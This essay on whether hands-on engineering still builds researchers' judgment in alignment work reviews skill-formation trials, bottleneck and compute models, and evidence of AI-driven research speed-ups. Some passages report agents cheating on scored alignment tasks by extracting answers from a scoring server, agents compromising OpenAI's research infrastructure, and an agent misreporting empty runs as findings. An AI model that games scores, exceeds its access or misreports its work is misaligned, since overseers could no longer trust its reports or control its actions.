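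| Contribution | Weak-to-strong supervision | Ten measurable failures | Language-model personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | A problem with one objective score, and models small enough to train in under two hours | Failures with public benchmarks, and models with room to improve | The question from an unpublished paper |
| Measurement design | Floor, ceiling, three datasets and tests on new data | Several benchmarks per failure, a hidden one, and checks for side effects | No score; a conference review form and AI reviewers |
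| Infrastructure | Workspaces without labels, a scoring server and a shared forum | A separate evaluator, protected test data and code monitors | A virtual machine, computing budgets and a software patch |
| Interpretation | Disqualifying hacks and diagnosing the failed transfer | Deciding how far the results generalise | Grading the paper |

Choosing the problem mostly took judgment, though Wen's team also had to know how long training would take and whether the small model could do better than guessing. Building the infrastructure was mostly engineering. Chen's team, for example, kept the hidden test data under a separate user account that the agents' processes had no permission to read. A coding agent could write much of this code from a clear specification, but someone has to know that the protection is necessary and check that it works.

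Interpreting results also takes engineering skill. A score of 97% could mean that an agent found a good method or that it extracted the answers from the server, and a person who can't follow the code has to trust another AI system to tell which. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, but they expect hard-to-verify methods to emerge if agents optimise only for outcomes.

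Measurement design takes both research judgment and engineering. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen's team read about 25 of its examples and 25 of the model's responses to check that the labels were right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. This takes patience and a clear idea of the failure, but almost no programming. Each benchmark also had to run in about 30 minutes, so the team sometimes replaced a slow grader with a faster one and verified that the two agreed.

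The scoring server leak is even harder to classify. If a failure counts as engineering only when the code departs from its specification, the leak was a failure of judgment, because the server returned exactly the scores it was supposed to return. But the person most likely to foresee the leak is someone used to securing systems against clever users, and most laboratories would call that person an engineer.

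### Direction-setting, or preparation

Anthropic concluded from the April study that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played," noting in the same passage that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. The conclusion is correct if direction-setting includes building the datasets, the scoring server and the tests on new data, but that work involves a good deal of engineering. If direction-setting means suggesting which methods to try, the August study found that agents could do without it.

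Another reading is that agents succeed only where people have already done the hard conceptual and engineering work. Wen and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern outside alignment. Agents ran 1,197 trials on improving how AI models are trained, and no person intervened during the search. Before launch, people had set the scoring metric, the rules, the files that agents could edit and the agents' specialist roles.

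The persona project complicates this second reading. The agent handled the engineering even though nobody had prepared a special environment for that question. But it lacked a reliable signal, such as a good score, of when an idea deserved more work. People's conceptual preparation therefore seems essential for now. Their engineering preparation also matters, because an agent with a score to raise will look for ways to cheat, and someone has to make cheating difficult.

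*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people must still do conceptual work that benchmarks alone can't complete. They must judge whether a good test result is evidence of how a model will behave once deployed, and whether all the evidence together is enough. Suppose five safety checks each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All five will miss it 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵) if their errors are independent, but they could all miss it 20% of the time if they share one mistaken assumption. Agents built on the same model may share assumptions more often than people do. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they think human judgment is also unreliable on such questions, so people may keep this work for years without doing it well.

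OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher several days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was relying on its own metrics. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

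By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, but that is a poor measure of who decides, since a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence. OpenAI says people still choose what to research, select which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

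OpenAI's account also suggests that demand for engineering is changing unevenly. Researchers now post fewer requests in a main technical support channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. But in July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions, and research teams had to rebuild their workflows to comply.

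## Whether hands-on engineering builds intuition about models

The people who caught the cheating agents and checked the benchmarks in these projects had presumably learned what to look for by running their own experiments, mostly before agents could run them. The case for judgment depends on newcomers being able to learn the same skill without doing that work.

Many researchers think that building experiments by hand improves people's judgment about them. In their view, good judgment depends on expectations about how models behave, since only someone who expects a probe to score about 70% will be suspicious of 95%. People form such expectations by repeatedly predicting a result, seeing what happens and correcting themselves, and building experiments by hand gives them many chances to do so. It also shows them details that a summary leaves out, such as which questions the model got wrong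 and how it phrased its answers. These researchers therefore expect people who hand the building to agents to judge worse, or never learn to judge well.

The claim about expectations is hard to dispute. Hugging Face's team found the shared random seed because they knew roughly how good their model should have been. It is much less clear that people have to build experiments themselves to form such expectations.

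### How researchers say they learn taste

Neel Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that performs badly at first and improves with training data, but research supplies little of that data. Someone who debugs code or interprets a single plot usually finds out within minutes or days whether they were right, while someone who chooses a project may wait months or years. Nanda therefore expects judgment about projects to develop last, and advises beginners to start with coding, running experiments and analysing data while they rely on mentors for direction.

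This supports the claim that people learn from repeated cycles, but Nanda doesn't think all the cycles have to come from one's own experiments. He recommends predicting a mentor's answer before asking, and guessing a paper's results before reading them. A large experiment might take a month, while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour. Mentors are less reliable than experiments, though, and the safety researchers in the *TASTE* study often disagreed with one another.

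Nanda also tells newcomers to use language models heavily, including for code, as long as they don't use them blindly. He thinks people learn taste through practice, but he doesn't conclude that they should write everything themselves.

Other practitioners put more weight on tedious details. One machine-learning researcher had expected to stop fixing broken tools with experience, but found that the problems only got bigger, going from installing software as a beginner to tracking down a numerical error halfway through a training run as an expert. A colleague added that new ideas often don't fit existing tools, so the more original an idea is, the deeper into the code its inventor has to go.

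These remarks are good evidence that details take up research time, but weaker evidence that details teach people about models. Fixing a deadlock between chips teaches an engineer how the chips communicate. But an engineer who discovers that a prompt template has been cutting off the end of every question learns why the model's answers looked odd, and will recognise that pattern next time.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their work with Claude and interviewed 53 of them. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of code that doesn't help directly, but that while doing so "you're building a model of how the system works". In this person's view, that learning no longer happens because Claude goes straight to the problem. Another employee was learning faster in some areas because exploring and testing ideas had become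 so quick. The interviewees came from across the company, and their tools were much weaker than today's, but researchers still disagree in the same way.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial of how AI help affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for making a program do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a record lookup that could handle missing records. Half could ask a chat assistant that saw their code and could supply a complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

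In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Some were typos, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and participants had to correct the misunderstanding to continue. Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group without AI learned more.

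They also watched recordings of the people who had AI, and sorted 24 of them by how they used it:

| Use of AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
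| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked more questions.

Later trials mostly agree that people learn less when AI writes the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe with either a coding agent that edited their files or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built better games in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Both groups then had to add features without the agent. The agent's users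 did only slightly better, despite starting from better code, and did worse after adjusting for the quality of that code.

Careful review helped only partly. Students who approved the agent's edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, while those who accepted them automatically answered 62%. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average, and they had started out knowing more about web development.

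Balepur and colleagues asked four kinds of question, and the agent's users did worse on all but one, which asked how the website would behave if someone changed a piece of its code. Those questions come closest to predicting the result of an experiment, so the finding is encouraging for people who delegate, but it is only a hint because each student answered at most three of them.

The losses don't seem to disappear quickly. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI did better on the coding task but worse on a quiz about it, and the gap was the same 48 hours later. AI help may also make people less persistent. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people did worse on their own and gave up more often after about ten minutes of AI help.

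In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who had AI explain things and faded for those who had it write the essay.

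The instructions may explain some of this disagreement. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could, so any time AI saved did not go toward learning. Contractor and Reyes' students spent the same amount of time with or without AI, but those who had it spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. If so, what researchers learn from working with agents depends a good deal on how they use the time saved.

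It also matters whether people stop building. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after they adopted agents and found no drop in their coding effort. But Anthropic's engineers, who have largely stopped typing code, are a better guide to what researchers at the leading companies will do.

### How far a library resembles a model

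Trio has documentation and fixed rules, and a programmer can learn the basics in an hour. Language models have no comparable documentation, and a rule that holds for one model may fail for the next. Similarly, one older lie-detector probe failed on Gemma 4.

A programmer who misunderstands Trio often gets an error message within seconds, but when the lie-detector team confused lying with talk about cars, nothing crashed and the score was excellent. Shen and Tamkin's participants learned from errors that the lie-detector experiment didn't produce, so writing the code by hand would not have corrected the team's mistake. It might have helped indirectly, if whoever loaded the data had looked at it.

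The trials are therefore better evidence about the software around a model than about the model itself. Someone who has never worked on a training framework will probably be slower to find a fault like the shared random seed. These experiments barely test whether that person will also be worse at guessing how a model responds to a new prompt.

### More experiments in the same time

The main reply to the intuition argument is that agents let researchers test more ideas, which is how they develop judgment. *Florian Dietz's Shortform* describes how Claude Code simplified the alignment researcher's idea into a testable experiment, wrote the code, made 400 calls to a model and analysed the results. This took about a day, with about two hours of Dietz's own time. Willison (2026) quotes a similar remark by the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to test a new idea by clumsily putting something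 together or asking a student to run a short experiment, and now needs only Claude Code and a few days of computing.

A simple calculation shows when the extra cycles make up for learning less from each. Suppose an experiment takes *b* hours to build, *r* hours to run and *i* hours to interpret, and agents make building *a* times faster. The number of experiments a person can complete in a given time then rises by a factor of:

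S = (b + r + i) / (b/a + r + i)

If the person now learns a fraction *k* of what they used to learn from each experiment, their judgment grows faster than before only when *k* is greater than 1/S.

If a hypothetical experiment takes 16 hours to build, 4 to run and 4 to interpret, building it eight times faster gives an S of 2.4, so a researcher learns more overall if they learn at least 42% as much from each experiment as before. If the same experiment takes 100 hours to run, S is only 1.13 and the threshold rises to 88%. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the four people who had AI write everything scored 58% as much as the group without AI (39/67). With a loss of that size, the researcher would learn more overall from the shorter experiments and less from the longer ones. Four people's scores on a software quiz are a poor estimate of *k*, but the calculation shows that the answer can depend on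 how long experiments take to run.

Researchers can also run several experiments at once, so waiting matters less. The time they have to interpret the results then becomes the limit, unless they skip that step. They learn little from an experiment whose result nobody predicted or examined.

Faster coding does far less to improve judgment about which projects to choose, because it can take years to learn whether a project was worthwhile, and those years aren't spent coding. The reply is therefore weakest for choosing projects, where people are still most needed.

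Papailiopoulos's account also suggests that the extra cycles may go to people who already have good judgment. The student who used to run the quick experiment learned something from it. Now the professor gets the answer sooner without the student, who has to find that practice elsewhere.

### Which part of the work teaches

The different parts of building an experiment by hand may teach very different amounts. Typing seems to teach almost nothing. Among the people in Shen and Tamkin's trial who used the assistant's code, nine pasted it and nine retyped it. The retypers took longer, but their quiz scores were not notably different.

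Debugging seems to teach much more, and agents now do much of it. When an agent fixes a fault, people mainly miss out on learning about the system that contained it. If the fault was in how the experiment prompts the model or reads its answers, they also miss a chance to learn about the model.

Reading what models write is probably the main source of intuition about how they behave, though none of these trials measured this. It requires hardly any programming, but agents make it easy to skip. In Dietz's experiment, eight copies of the agent evaluated the results and Claude wrote the qualitative analysis. In the study of ten alignment failures, Anthropic had a model search the agents' records for cheating. No team could read some 1,600 records closely, but someone who reads none of them depends entirely on the monitoring model's reports.

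People who delegate engineering work can still predict results, but they are under less pressure to do so. A programmer makes small predictions all the time, because code that rests on a wrong belief often fails. Someone who delegates has to make predictions deliberately. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) suggests that newcomers form a hypothesis before they prompt an agent, try to predict what might fail, and occasionally work through a problem by hand.

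If this is right, a researcher can let agents write and debug most of the code and still keep most of what builds intuition about models, by writing down predictions and reading plenty of raw outputs. The researcher would mainly lose understanding of the software, which still matters to anyone who has to work out whether a strange number comes from the model or from a bug.

### Keeping an intuition and acquiring one

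Experts may be able to delegate to AI more safely than beginners. A senior engineer at Anthropic mostly used AI for work where they could already recognise the right answer, which they had learned to do by doing software engineering "the hard way". The engineer thought someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving.

Some evidence from outside programming supports this. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by the economist David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later, unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, states that the tool came with training in how to use it, so lawyers who get the tool alone may not benefit as much.

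But experienced people also learn less with AI when the material is new to them. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been coding for at least seven years, and those with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience. Alignment researchers repeatedly have to learn something new, because each generation of models behaves a little differently, and what someone learned about the models of 2024 only partly applies in 2026.

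Established skills can also fade. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports early evidence that relying on AI weakens the abilities of practising physicians and software engineers. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to maintain their skills. An experienced alignment researcher might need less practice, such as reading a few hundred answers from each new model, because an expert already knows what would be surprising. A beginner may not notice anything odd in the same answers.

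### A direct test

The trials described here covered software, school subjects and legal drafting. A direct test would measure whether people who build alignment experiments by hand become better at predicting and interpreting models' behaviour.

A trial could randomly assign newcomers to three groups for three months. One group would write its own code, another would use agents however it liked, and the third would use agents but would have to write down a prediction before each run and read 50 raw outputs afterwards. The third group is important because existing trials, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, randomise which tool people use but not how they use it. Everyone should get the same working hours and computing budget, so that the people with agents can run more experiments if that helps them learn.

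At the end, everyone would take a test without AI. They would forecast the results of unpublished experiments on a model none of them had used, and review several write-ups, some with a planted flaw like the unmatched topics. The researchers could score the forecasts by average squared error, as Kanke did with models, and repeat the test six months later.

The main obstacle is the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about:

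n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's 0.74 requires 29 people per group. Detecting half that effect requires about 115 per group, or 345 across the three groups, which is a lot for a small field. Training programmes could reach that number by combining several intakes, but the test would still cover only judgment about experiments, because three months is far too short to find out who chooses better projects.

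## What now limits how fast alignment experiments get done

People who defend the value of engineering also argue that it is still a bottleneck in alignment projects, so a good engineer gets more research done whether or not the work builds intuition.

If something is a bottleneck, relaxing it speeds up the whole process. Imagine a team that can build 3 experiments a week. Its chips could run 8, its members have time to check the results of 6, and it comes up with 10 ideas a week that are worth testing. The scarcest of these sets the pace:

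experiments finished per week = min(3 built, 8 run, 6 checked, 10 worth testing) = 3

Agents then make building eight times faster. The team could now build 24 experiments a week but finishes only 6, because nobody has time to check more. Agents that build even faster would not raise that number. If the team doubles its time for checking, it finishes 8 a week, which is as many as its chips can run. A team member who remembers engineering as the bottleneck is right about the period before agents, but it no longer is.

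Real teams have more room to adjust. They can check their work less carefully, shrink an experiment, or have an engineer rewrite the code to need fewer chips, so a little more of almost any input helps a little. The useful comparison is how much faster the whole project would go with, say, 10% more of each input. Queues also help identify the main limit, because work piles up in front of the slowest stage.

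### Engineering

METR has tried to measure how much better tools speed up engineering. In its early-2025 trial, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task and found that AI slowed experienced developers by 20%, but that result dates from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably included the people who gained most from it, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could no longer reliably count hours for developers who ran several agents at once.

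The refusals show that developers valued the tools, but the developers in the first trial had also believed that AI was helping them. A METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 has the same weakness because it relies on self-reports. When asked how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, workers gave median answers ranging from 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to doubt that the gain was so large.

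METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone an AI model. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new examples. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times (8 / 4.4). Because the task was fixed, participants could not inflate the gain by switching to tasks that AI does well.

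Engineering of this kind evidently still took human time with Opus 4.6, and a better model saved much of it. But the 1.8 figure compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much the people contributed. An agent working alone might have done nearly as well. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show whether strong engineers gained more than weak ones, which is the most useful thing to know when choosing a career.

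The effect on a whole project depends on how much of the project consists of such work. If it takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *a* times faster, while everything else stays the same, then:

project speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/a)

If *a* is 1.8, a project that is 40% engineering goes 1.22 times as fast, and one that is 10% engineering goes 1.05 times as fast. Each improvement in agents shrinks the share of time that the next improvement can save. Even instant engineering would make the first project only 1.67 times as fast and the second 1.11 times as fast.

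The closest thing to a direct test on whole research projects comes from outside AI. Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but didn't submit or post more papers. This is consistent with coding limiting how many projects people could start and something else limiting how many they could finish.

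It is weak evidence for that conclusion, though. Many people in the control group used AI anyway, and many with free access didn't. For data analysis, 42% of the people with access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group. Six months is also a short time to finish a social science paper, so some of the extra projects may still produce papers in 2027. Researchers who had already chosen to use agents did produce more than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

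Agents speed up some kinds of engineering much more than others. In *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*, Andrew Ng, who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, finds that agents help most with the visible parts of websites, then with the servers behind them, then with infrastructure (keeping large systems fast and reliable), and least with research. Ng rarely trusts agents with critical infrastructure decisions because the trade-offs are complex, finding a good design takes a period of testing, and finding a subtle network fault can take deep expertise.

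Both sides of the dispute can use this ranking. Agents help Ng's researchers write code and keep track of more experiments, yet Ng expects hardly more from research teams than before, which suggests that coding wasn't what limited them. But infrastructure is also engineering, and Ng says it still needs skilled people. Ng's account is one manager's impression, and agents have solved some hard infrastructure problems, such as finding the debugging flag that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs. Still, the account fits the difference between the lie-detector experiment, which an agent can build in an afternoon, and a month-long training run on hundreds of chips.

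### Research compute

Faster engineers produce more experiments, and experiments need chips. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a rough formula for the trade-off in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour means how many times faster the whole staff effectively works, and compute means how many times more computing power it has for experiments. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that doubling both would double the speed of progress.

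In Thomas Kwa's simplest model, an eightfold rise in code gives a researcher uplift of 2.83. With no extra compute, this speeds up progress by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Kwa calculates that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of 3.52.

The formula doesn't allow for a strict bottleneck, because 10% more labour always adds 5.4% to progress and 10% more compute always adds 4.4%, however scarce the other input is. Greenblatt thinks this is reasonable for increases of less than about thirtyfold, but is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, with either labour or compute having the larger one. An uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress 2.07 times if labour has the larger exponent, but only 1.37 times if compute does. Neither the formula nor the range of exponents comes from measurements of alignment research.

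Greenblatt also notes that hiring more people is much less useful than making the same people faster. So a laboratory that doubles its engineering staff shouldn't expect the 1.46-fold gain the formula gives for doubling everyone's speed.

Engineering is only part of labour, so speeding up engineering alone helps less than speeding up all labour. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because researchers also do other work, experiments need compute, and AI progress doesn't come only from better algorithms.

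METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that the combined effect has since become much larger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The earlier period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

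METR's estimate is rough. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself. Still, Anthropic's private estimate, just below two, was close to METR's.

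METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli replied that compute for experiments could still explain much of it. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because ideas they can't test are worth little. Tadepalli counts those chips separately and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

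Greenblatt's formula makes the reasoning clear. Suppose AI makes labour *K* times more productive, and the company responds by raising research compute by a factor of K^m. Progress then rises by K^(0.55 + 0.45m), and AI's share of the joint effect, measured in logarithms, is:

AI's share = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45m)

If compute grows in proportion to labour, *m* is 1 and AI's share of the joint effect is 55%. That splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. If *m* is 0.3, because extra chips were expensive or Anthropic needed them for customers, AI's share rises to 80% of the joint effect. Tadepalli's argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, so the size of *m* remains its weak point.

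AI could also be credited with both parts of the acceleration if Anthropic added the chips because AI had made its researchers productive enough to use them. But the extra productivity would have achieved less without the chips, and that matters more for finding bottlenecks. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and chips makes it twice as fast.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". If the quotation is accurate, it is consistent with METR's finding, because a company that can keep buying chips may never hit a hard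 limit on compute even though its researchers always want more.

### Human attention

The pace of alignment experiments now depends on how quickly people can check what AI agents produce. Researchers can buy more chips and save ideas for later, but an experiment that nobody has checked may be worse than none.

Epoch AI found an example when it gave models some of its own research tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who trusted its summary.

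If 22% of runs are empty, a person who reads ten at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one empty answer (1 − 0.78¹⁰). Someone who has run many evaluations would think of a length limit almost at once. That kind of engineering skill lets a person check many more experiments in a day than someone who has to read everything with equal care.

When experiments are cheap, people quickly run out of time to check them. The 415 small experiments in Kanke's study of model-designed research cost a few dollars each, perhaps $2,000 in all. At half an hour each, a person would need 207 hours to check them, or more than five working weeks. AI auditors did the checking in that study, and AI also did much of the monitoring in the projects on alignment failures. Using AI auditors is the obvious way to relax this limit, with people checking samples of the work they pass.

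Scientists report a similar shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists about their use of AI. They estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI's output. In terms of the invented team, work is queuing for testing and checking. But many scientists test hypotheses in experiments on cells or chemicals, which agents can't speed up much, so the backlog may be less typical of alignment research than the need for checking.

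At Anthropic, where AI agents already work several times as many hours as employees, human attention is probably the scarcest input for ordinary experiments. It is also harder to increase than compute, because a new colleague needs months to learn a project well enough to spot problems in its results, and takes up other people's attention in the meantime.

### Good ideas

Good ideas may be scarce even when there is a backlog of untested hypotheses, because most of those hypotheses may be mediocre. People who argue that ideas limit research mean good ideas, and they claim that agents mainly use up the easier questions.

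In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, who compare research to picking apples. An agent is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people have missed, but can't reach the rest. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of professional work. Running the agent again doesn't yield a second week's worth, because it has already found the improvements it is able to find.

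Adding agents speeds up work only on questions they can already answer, while a person can usually go on to harder ones. Suppose a topic has 100 open questions and agents can answer the easiest 40. A team whose agents answer 10 a week will run out of questions they can answer after four weeks. With twice as many agents, it will run out after two. The team then needs a better model or a person who can answer the harder questions.

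Iyer concludes that research taste is the main limit on how far AI can speed up research, and points out that research productivity had been falling for decades before agents arrived, even as the number of researchers grew. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experience training models. Lambert argues that agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's prediction error, while the best researchers make many ideas work together, so adding agents and compute to a problem produces increasing repetition. In March, Lambert expected AI progress to look closer to linear than exponential.

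METR has since found that Anthropic's pace has doubled, which counts against the forecast, though not necessarily against the reasoning behind it. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier for agents. But the difficulty of the tasks agents can handle isn't fixed. The estimate of a week's worth of improvements was for the models of March, and several stronger ones have arrived since. On the broader question of whether AI can automate AI research, Epoch AI's early answer was still no (Owen, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

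Some easy work in alignment research recurs because each new model reopens questions that researchers had answered for the previous one, such as whether an old lie detector still works or a familiar kind of misbehaviour has returned. Agents can rerun these tests with little help, and someone needs to do it. Easy, useful work should therefore run out more slowly in alignment than in optimising one algorithm. Rerunning tests won't help much with questions that lack a good test, such as whether lies told on request resemble strategic deception.

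A shortage of good ideas can also lead to wasted experiments, which are harder to notice than idle agents. In the invented team, the agents would keep using the chips to test ideas that weren't worth testing, and the number of finished experiments would still look healthy. This is one reason a team can be short of good ideas for a long time without anyone noticing.

### How the limit depends on the size of the experiment

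Engineering is probably no longer the main limit on how fast a small, clearly specified experiment gets done. It still limits large training runs, mainly because engineering mistakes there waste so much compute.

If a chip-hour costs $3, each lost day of a run on 384 chips, like Hugging Face's, costs about $27,600 (384 × 24 × $3). An engineer who finds a fault like the shared random seed one day sooner saves that amount. On the lie-detector experiment, the same skill would save a few cents of computing and perhaps an hour of someone's time.

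If the compute exponent in Greenblatt's formula were 0.1 for small experiments and 0.8 for large training runs (both invented figures), a researcher uplift of 2.83 would speed up the small experiments 2.55 times and the large runs only 1.23 times. Agents should therefore draw researchers towards small experiments, where the same effort gets more done. That could leave fewer people studying problems that appear only at scale.

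Engineers can also ease the limit on compute by making code faster, as in METR's pilot, where the task was to speed up a fine-tuning script. A team whose scripts run twice as fast can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. In the original formula, that multiplies progress by 2^0.45, a 37% gain. But agents are unusually good at this work, because the goal is clear and a computer can time the result, so a team may get much of the gain without employing a specialist.

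### Laboratories, non-profits and independent researchers

What limits the speed of alignment experiments depends as much on where people work as on the size of the experiment. The entries below are inferences from the evidence, since these studies didn't compare the three settings.

| Setting | Likely limit on small experiments | Likely limit on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Attention and good ideas | Compute, and engineers who can keep the run going |
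| Non-profit with little compute | Attention and good ideas, with compute close behind | Compute, often ruling the project out |
| Independent researcher | The researcher's own time, and sometimes model fees | Compute, ruling the project out |

Frontier laboratories have much larger budgets. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A human proposal in the *TASTE* study needed up to $60,000 of computing in total, about what Anthropic spends in 50 seconds. Most of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers and training new models, and an alignment team has to compete for its share. For a small experiment, though, the team is far more likely to run short of people's time than of chips.

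Large runs are different even there. Every chip that an alignment team uses for a month is one that the company can't use for its next model or its customers, so the limit may be a manager's decision rather than a physical shortage. Such runs also need infrastructure engineers, and Ng found that agents help them less than they help people who build websites. (Keeping safety systems running in products needs engineers too, though research throughput isn't the point of that job.)

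A non-profit can still do a good deal. The agents' work on weak-to-strong supervision cost about $18,000, which is a lot for a small organisation but less than many researchers earn in three months. Non-profits are at a disadvantage when a promising method needs testing on a large model. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, and by Greenblatt's formula a tripling multiplies progress by about 1.64. A laboratory and a non-profit may have equally good engineers and ideas and get the same uplift of 2.83, but if only the laboratory triples its research compute, it speeds up 2.9 times and the non-profit 1.77 times.

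A non-profit in that position would gain more from choosing questions it can study with small models than from hiring another person to write experiment code. It might still want an engineer who can use limited compute more efficiently, or who can tell from a small pilot that a large run would fail. That work takes both engineering skill and judgment, and a small organisation probably can't afford to hire for them separately.

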